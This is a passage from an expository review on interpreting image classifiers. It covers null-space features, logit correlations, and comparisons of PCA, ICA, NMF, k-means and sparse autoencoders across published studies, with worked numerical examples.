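To find out what the null space contains, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, split each feature vector into a part that affects the logits and a part in the null space. Removing the null-space part gives a second feature vector with the same logits. To interpret the change, the researchers trained a linear "translator" for each network, which converts its features into the space where CLIP represents both pictures and text. They measured two angles there:

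- The image score is the angle between the translated features before and after the removal. It measures any change in content.
- The attribute score is the change in the angle to a description, such as "an image of a jellyfish". It measures whether the features have moved towards or away from that description.

In the researchers' example pictures, image scores below about 10° and attribute scores below about 3° meant barely visible changes. Their online demo, *SING*, treats an image score above 12° or an attribute score above 4° in either direction as substantial.

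Yadid and colleagues applied the method to five ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 feature vectors from each. In ResNet-50, the removal changed the angle to the correct class's description more for some classes than for others, and porcupines and sports cars were among the most affected. ResNet-50's features therefore contain information about these classes that its logits do not use. In DinoViT, a vision transformer first trained without labels, the change was usually below 1°. The classes most affected in one network were not reliably the most affected in the other, so the pictures alone do not explain the differences between classes.

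The researchers also moved features within the null space. Starting from sports cars, they shifted the features towards the description "an image of a jellyfish" until the image score reached 40°. The angle to that description changed by 12.0° in ResNet-50 and 5.0° in DinoViT. The logits stayed the same, so both networks would still have classified the features as "sports car".

These shifted features may not match any real photograph. The translator learned from the features of real pictures, so its output for artificial features is an extrapolation. Even for real pictures, it is not exact. In a test on 2,000 pictures from 16 classes, the linear translator's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with CLIP's own representation.

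Comparisons between networks are also difficult because their null spaces differ in size. In the supplementary code for *Make it SING*, DinoViT has 1,024 features, so its null space may have only 24 dimensions, about 2% of its feature space. In ResNet-50, the null space makes up at least half of the feature space. ResNet-50 therefore has much more room for unused information about the classes, whatever the effect of its training. Comparing networks with the same number of features would separate the effect of null-space size from that of training.

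### Do the scores vary together on other pictures?

If all the dog breeds lie close together in one of Lu's plots, the most cautious reading is that their scores vary together over the pictures in the table. Even this may not hold for other pictures, because the covariance of the logits depends on the covariance of the features.

For example, suppose the dog logit is fur + snout and the cat logit is fur − snout, where "snout" measures the length of the animal's snout. The covariance of the logits is then the variance of fur minus the variance of snout.

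| Pictures | Variance of fur | Variance of snout | Correlation of dog and cat logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and objects of all kinds | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Furry pets only | 0.5 | 1 | −0.33 |

The same network groups dogs with cats on one set of pictures and contrasts them on another, so the groups depend on the pictures as well as the network. Yadid and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that decompose a network's features. They argue that the resulting axes reflect the covariance of the dataset and not the geometry of the classifier's decisions.

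Comparing the rows of W, as Filus and Domańska did, avoids the choice of pictures, but the result depends on the choice of feature axes, which is also arbitrary. In the earlier example, the cosine between the dog and car weights is 0 in network A and −0.8 in network B, although the two networks always give the same answers. The covariance of the logits depends on the pictures but not on the axes, so it is the same in both networks.

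A claim about the network in general would require repeating the analysis on several sets of pictures. Photographs of animals and objects against plain backgrounds would be especially useful because they would help show whether the dog group comes from shared settings such as lawns and living rooms. If it does, the group would probably disappear in these photographs.

### Do the breeds share a feature direction?

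A stronger claim is that one direction in the features distinguishes dogs of all breeds from other animals. Testing this requires looking at h. Finding a direction that separates the two groups is not enough, because with 2,048 features a linear classifier can separate almost any small collection of class averages.

A fairer test would fit a direction that separates half of the dog breeds from wolves, foxes and cats, then check whether it also separates the other half from them. Success would show that the breeds share something in the features, beyond what each one has separately. The test should also use new pictures of wolves, foxes and cats, preferably including species not used in the fitting.

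By linear identifiability, if a network meets the diversity condition, an invertible linear map relates its features to those of any other network with the same outputs and the same number of features. Such a map cannot remove a direction that separates two sets of pictures, so both networks pass this test or both fail it. In ResNet-50, by contrast, the separating direction could lie in the null space, so a network with the same outputs might lack it.

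### Does the network use a "dog" feature?

A feature direction that separates dogs from other animals may still have no effect on the network's outputs. Showing that the network uses it requires changing the features along that direction and checking whether the outputs change.

Networks A and B show why the outputs alone cannot predict the result. Take the picture with fur 3 and wheels 1, and remove the part of its features that lies along the dog class's weight vector w:

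h_new = h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w

In network B, w = (2, −1), so w·h = 14 − 5 = 9 and ‖w‖² = 5. Subtracting 9/5 of (2, −1) from (7, 5) leaves (3.4, 6.8).

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Features before | (3, 1) | (7, 5) |
| Features after | (0, 1) | (3.4, 6.8) |
| Dog logit, before and after | 9 → 0 | 9 → 0 |
| Car logit, before and after | 3 → 3 | 3 → 10.2 |

The dog logit falls to zero in both networks, but in B the car logit more than triples because the edit also raises the amount of "wheels" from 1 to 3.4. The increase does not show that network B uses dog features to suppress cars. Removing only the fur from network B requires subtracting 3 × (2, 1), which leaves (1, 2) and logits of 0 for dog and 3 for car. The direction that measures a quantity thus differs from the direction that changes only that quantity, just as ICA's demixing rows differ from its mixing columns.

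In ResNet-50, one could take a component of the logits on which many dog classes have high loadings, set its value for each dog picture to its average over all pictures, and recompute the logits with the other components unchanged. One would then measure how often a dog picture gets an answer that is not a dog. Two controls similar to those of Yadid and colleagues would help interpret the result. A shift of the same length in a random direction shows how much damage any change of that size does, and a shift in the null space should do none. If dog pictures often lost their dog labels, pictures of other things kept theirs, and random shifts had little effect, the last layer would depend on this component to recognise dogs.

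The experiment would not show whether earlier layers combine fur, ears and snout into a single "dog" feature or detect each one separately and leave the last layer to add them up. Covering parts of the pictures would help distinguish these cases. Suppose covering a husky's snout lowers the component's value by 2, covering its ears also lowers it by 2, and covering both lowers it by 4. The effects add up, as one would expect from separate detectors. If covering either one hardly changed the value but covering both lowered it sharply, some layer before the last would have to combine the two cues, because a weighted sum of separate detectors cannot behave this way.

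## What decomposing hidden layers shows by comparison

A hidden layer also turns each picture into a list of numbers, called activations, with one number per unit or "neuron". PCA and ICA can decompose these activations as well as class scores, which gives a way to check Lu's judgment that ICA is easier to read than PCA. Hidden-layer components take more work to interpret because their weights are on unnamed neurons instead of 1,000 named classes, so an analyst has to work out what each component means from the pictures that give it high or low values.

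Single neurons can be hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Most studies of image networks have therefore tested whether components are easier to interpret than neurons, and few have compared PCA with ICA.

### PCA and ICA in the first layers of GoogLeNet

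Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) made one direct comparison in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. They began with an artificial layer for which they knew the right answer. Its 28 edge and stripe filters differed in three properties: the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and the order of light and dark. They fitted each method with three and with six components, generated images for points along each component, and looked for a property that changed steadily from one end to the other.

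ICA recovered all three properties, while PCA missed the angle. Two other methods recovered none: non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which rebuilds the activations as a sum of parts with no negative numbers, and locally linear embedding, which is designed to preserve the relations between neighbouring points.

Dey and colleagues then studied the first two layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They passed a million ImageNet pictures through the network, recorded the activations at one random position in each picture, and fitted 16 components. Other researchers had already sorted the neurons of these layers by hand, which suggested seven properties to look for, including four colour contrasts. ICA recovered all seven in both layers. PCA missed the contrast between green and red in both layers and the spacing of stripes in the first layer.

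The researchers suggest that PCA fails because its components must be perpendicular. ICA's components are perpendicular only after whitening, so they can lie at other angles in the original activations. Near-ties between eigenvalues could also contribute, if PCA mixes properties that have similar variances. That might explain why PCA missed the angle in the artificial layer but the spacing in the real one.

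These results support Lu's verdict, but the researchers judged the images themselves, knowing what they hoped to see, and they acknowledge the danger of confirmation bias. The properties were also very simple, and it's much less clear what the right components would be in a layer that responds to faces or wheels.

### Components against single neurons

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), a later paper by the same group, dropped ICA and compared PCA with individual neurons in AlexNet. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance, while it took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. No other set of 42 directions can capture more variance, so PCA was certain to do at least as well as neurons, but the size of the gap shows how widely the layer's information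 is spread across them.

In their other tests, neither components nor neurons were guaranteed to do better. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. In a study, 22 participants saw two rows of images for the same component or neuron, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and had to pick the row that changed smoothly. In every layer, they did better on average with principal components than with neurons. Someone can pass this test without being able to name what changes, so it measures smoothness more directly than meaning.

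Neurons still match more visual concepts than random directions do. When Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the number of different visual concepts they could match to an axis fell by 80%. This is compatible with the PCA results, since principal components are not random directions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study using NMF, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, and collected 16,835 answers from 481 people about ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or an NMF component, beside nine contrasting ones, and chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine. They did better with NMF components than with neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was more readable than VGG-16 only when people judged NMF components.

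### A score that k-means wins

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared more methods by using a formula in place of human judgments. For each direction, they took the five pictures with the highest values and averaged the similarity of every pair. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two pictures produce in a separate network. They applied this score to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

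Klindt and colleagues got the highest score with k-means, a clustering algorithm that sorts pictures into a chosen number of groups and describes each group by its centre. They used these centres as directions. The centres scored −0.0159 on average, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, a kind of network described below. The units are arbitrary, and higher is better. The centres also scored higher than single neurons, PCA, ICA and NMF. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made little difference.

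The researchers checked LPIPS against human answers about neurons in an ImageNet network. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with people reached 0.71 only in early layers, so they studied an early layer. The advantage of k-means over neurons was largest when they measured similarity by average colour and smallest when they used class. The LPIPS score is therefore of little use for judging groups such as dogs or vehicles.

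The scoring also favours clustering, because pictures near the same cluster centre have similar activations overall, while the top pictures for an ICA component need only have high values on that component. If a component responded to stripes, its top pictures might be a zebra, a crosswalk and a deckchair. A person could name the component immediately, but the pictures might get a low score because they would have little else in common.

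### PCA within one class

PCA can be useful even when its components are not the most readable. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) used it to find misleading cues, such as a bird feeder that makes a network predict "hummingbird" when there is no bird. The paper ran a separate PCA for each ImageNet class and calculated how much each component adds to that class's logit.

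For class k, they multiply each of a picture's penultimate features by the class's weight for that feature:

uⱼ = wₖⱼhⱼ

These products and the bias add up to the logit. PCA on the lists u from all the training pictures of class k gives components v₁, v₂ and so on. If ū is the average list for the class, the share of component l is

αₗ = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × vₗ·(u − ū)

The second factor is the picture's value on the component, and the first factor converts that value into a change in the logit. Because the components are perpendicular and together span the whole space, the shares add up exactly to the difference between the picture's logit and the class average.

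Suppose a class's logit adds up only two features, and a picture has u − ū = (1, 3), so the logit is 4 above average. The picture's values on the components (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are 2.6 and 1.8. Multiplying each value by the sum of its component's entries, 1.4 and 0.2, gives shares of 3.64 and 0.36. The first component accounts for 91% of the increase, even though the two values are fairly close. Reversing a component's sign reverses the sign of both its value and the sum of its entries, so PCA's arbitrary signs don't affect the shares.

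Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. For each of the 128 components with the most variance in each class, they started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels to increase the component's share. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then looked at these images and at the training pictures with the largest shares, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 misleading cues remained, in 230 classes.

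For hummingbirds, the second component represented bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training pictures. Graffiti counted as evidence for freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. The researchers found real photographs that showed a cue without its object, and four ImageNet classifiers wrongly identified the object, as the component predicted. The published photographs are selected examples, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. To reduce the errors, the researchers subtracted a misleading component's share from the logit whenever that share was positive, which hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

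Lu's method could not have found these cues this way, because it doesn't separate the evidence for a class from the class's score. But class-wise PCA needs labelled pictures and the network's weights. The researchers did not try ICA, so their results don't show whether PCA or ICA is easier to read.

### Sparse autoencoders and the return of ICA

Much of this work on PCA, NMF and k-means is now history, because sparse autoencoders have become the standard tool for decomposing hidden layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations h as a weighted sum of directions:

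h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M + constant

Training reduces the squared error while keeping most of the strengths z at zero for each input. The number of directions, M, can be many times the number of neurons, whereas ordinary ICA returns at most one component per dimension. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, a sparse autoencoder can give each feature its own direction, which ordinary ICA cannot do.

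ICA had nevertheless shown promise on embeddings. Yamagiwa and colleagues, whose tests on words also favoured ICA over PCA, fitted it separately to word embeddings in several languages and found axes that matched across them. They also found that word axes matched axes for an image network's features. Axes that recur in separately trained networks are unlikely to be artefacts of a single fitted rotation. Lu's components have not been tested in a comparable way.

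The most thorough recent case for ICA concerns language models only. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, fitted it to the hidden layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activations per layer. Each activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. They argue that ICA had earned a poor reputation partly because standard software often fails on such data. They made three changes:

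- They rescale every activation to length 1, so that a few very large ones cannot dominate.
- If the fit does not fully settle, they still accept it when 95% of its components have, and mark the rest as unstable.
- If even that fails, they halve the number of components and try again.

With the full number of components, the standard procedure converged for only two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Rescaling raised this to eight, and the 95% rule raised it to ten.

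To find out whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 stable ones at random from each model. Annotators proposed a label for each, then wrote sentences that should or should not activate the component. One component, labelled "gaming language", had a value of 21.5 in a sentence of advice about fighting a dragon and 0.16 in a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. Annotators labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence. A second expert tested those labels and found 121 supported and six partly supported.

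Drawing components at random is a clear improvement on Lu's table of four chosen classes. But the annotators did not do the same labeling for PCA components, sparse autoencoder features or random directions, so the audit shows that ICA components are often readable but not that they are more readable than the alternatives. Many ICA components were also narrow, with 87 given labels that described single words or short phrases. Components with higher kurtosis tended to become active with less preceding text.

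The comparison with PCA comes from the SAEBench benchmark. In its sparse probing test, a linear classifier must recognise a property of a text, such as its topic, from only a few components. Unlike in Lu's zero-shot test, the classifier cannot combine all the components, so its accuracy depends on whether one axis captures the topic or the topic is spread across many. The classifier was consistently more accurate with ICA components than with PCA components in all three models, and ICA was competitive with published sparse autoencoders.

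Another test sets a topic's most relevant components to zero and checks whether this leaves classifiers for other topics unaffected. ICA did better than sparse autoencoders when the test removed a small or medium number of components, but not when the test removed many. Liu and Han caution that the result can depend on the benchmark's settings.

Many ICA components were moderately similar to a direction found by the autoencoders, but others had no close match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, leaves open whether ICA is just a simple baseline or a method that researchers have underestimated. The survey is less positive about PCA, which did worse than most alternatives in recent tests of detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour.

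### Why different methods come out ahead

| | Data | Number of components | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | GoogLeNet's class scores | 20 or 200 | reading of charts and top classes | ICA clearer than PCA |
| Dey and colleagues | first two layers of GoogLeNet | 16 | expected properties found, out of seven | ICA 7 and 7, PCA 5 and 6 |
| Klindt and colleagues | early layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 | 256 in the main comparison | similarity of the top five pictures | k-means ahead of PCA and ICA |
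| Musil and Mareček | word embeddings | 512 | intruder test | ICA ahead of PCA |
| Liu and Han | hidden layers of three language models | up to one per dimension | accuracy with few components | ICA ahead of PCA |

ICA comes out ahead in every row that ranks it against PCA, and the success of k-means doesn't contradict this. But most of the careful testing was on words. For image networks, the hidden-layer evidence covers edges, stripes and colours in the earliest layers, while Lu's groups of classes come from the network's outputs. None of these studies ranks the two methods in the deeper layers of an image classifier.

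NMF's performance depends heavily on the measure. It failed completely for Dey's group but beat single neurons in the study by Colin's group with 481 people. Dey's group wanted an axis along which a property changes from one extreme to the other, such as from light above dark to dark above light. An NMF component cannot go below zero, so it has no opposite end. Colin's group asked only whether the pictures at the high end had something in common, which suits NMF.

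Adding principal components leaves the earlier ones unchanged, whereas ICA, NMF and k-means can return a different set whenever the number of components changes. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) points out that NMF returns the neurons themselves when it has as many components as neurons. The activations are already non-negative, so the neurons rebuild them without error. A fair comparison would therefore repeat each method with several numbers of components.

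A good readability score can also come from sparsity alone. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, decomposed lists of numbers that describe points on satellite images. In one of their two datasets, 88% of the autoencoder's features matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, and most of these matched none. A typical dimension of the original lists matched 12. An autoencoder with random directions that stayed fixed during training produced much the same pattern as the trained one. Learning the directions mainly improved the reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained. ICA also looks for sparse components, so tests of Lu's groups need a similar control.

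### What class scores offer and what they leave out

The main advantage of Lu's approach is that every axis of the original table is a named class. A component's top classes therefore suggest what it represents before anyone looks at an image, and software can compare them with WordNet. The analysis needs only the network's outputs, so it works on a classifier whose weights and hidden layers are inaccessible, as long as it returns scores for all classes. The scores also have the same meaning in every network with the same class list, whereas comparing hidden layers requires first working out which directions correspond.

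Directions in the penultimate features can be described using the class names. Moving the features along a direction v changes the logits by Wv, a list of 1,000 numbers, one per class. A direction that raises the scores of many dog breeds would be easy to recognise from this list. The method doesn't apply directly to earlier layers, because the nonlinear steps after them make the effect on the logits depend on the picture.

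Similar classes can also form groups in hidden features. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected features from about 1,700 vision models. In the model they examined most closely, one axis separated cats from dogs and bears, and another separated dogs from bears. They obtained these axes with UMAP, a nonlinear method, so PCA or ICA might not find the same ones.

Hidden layers are more informative about anything smaller or more general than a class. Their components can represent the angle of an edge, a contrast between green and red, or an object that isn't on the class list. Class scores reflect such features only when the features raise or lower them, and directions in the null space do neither. For example, a bird feeder may raise the hummingbird score, but so does a hummingbird, and the class list doesn't include feeders.
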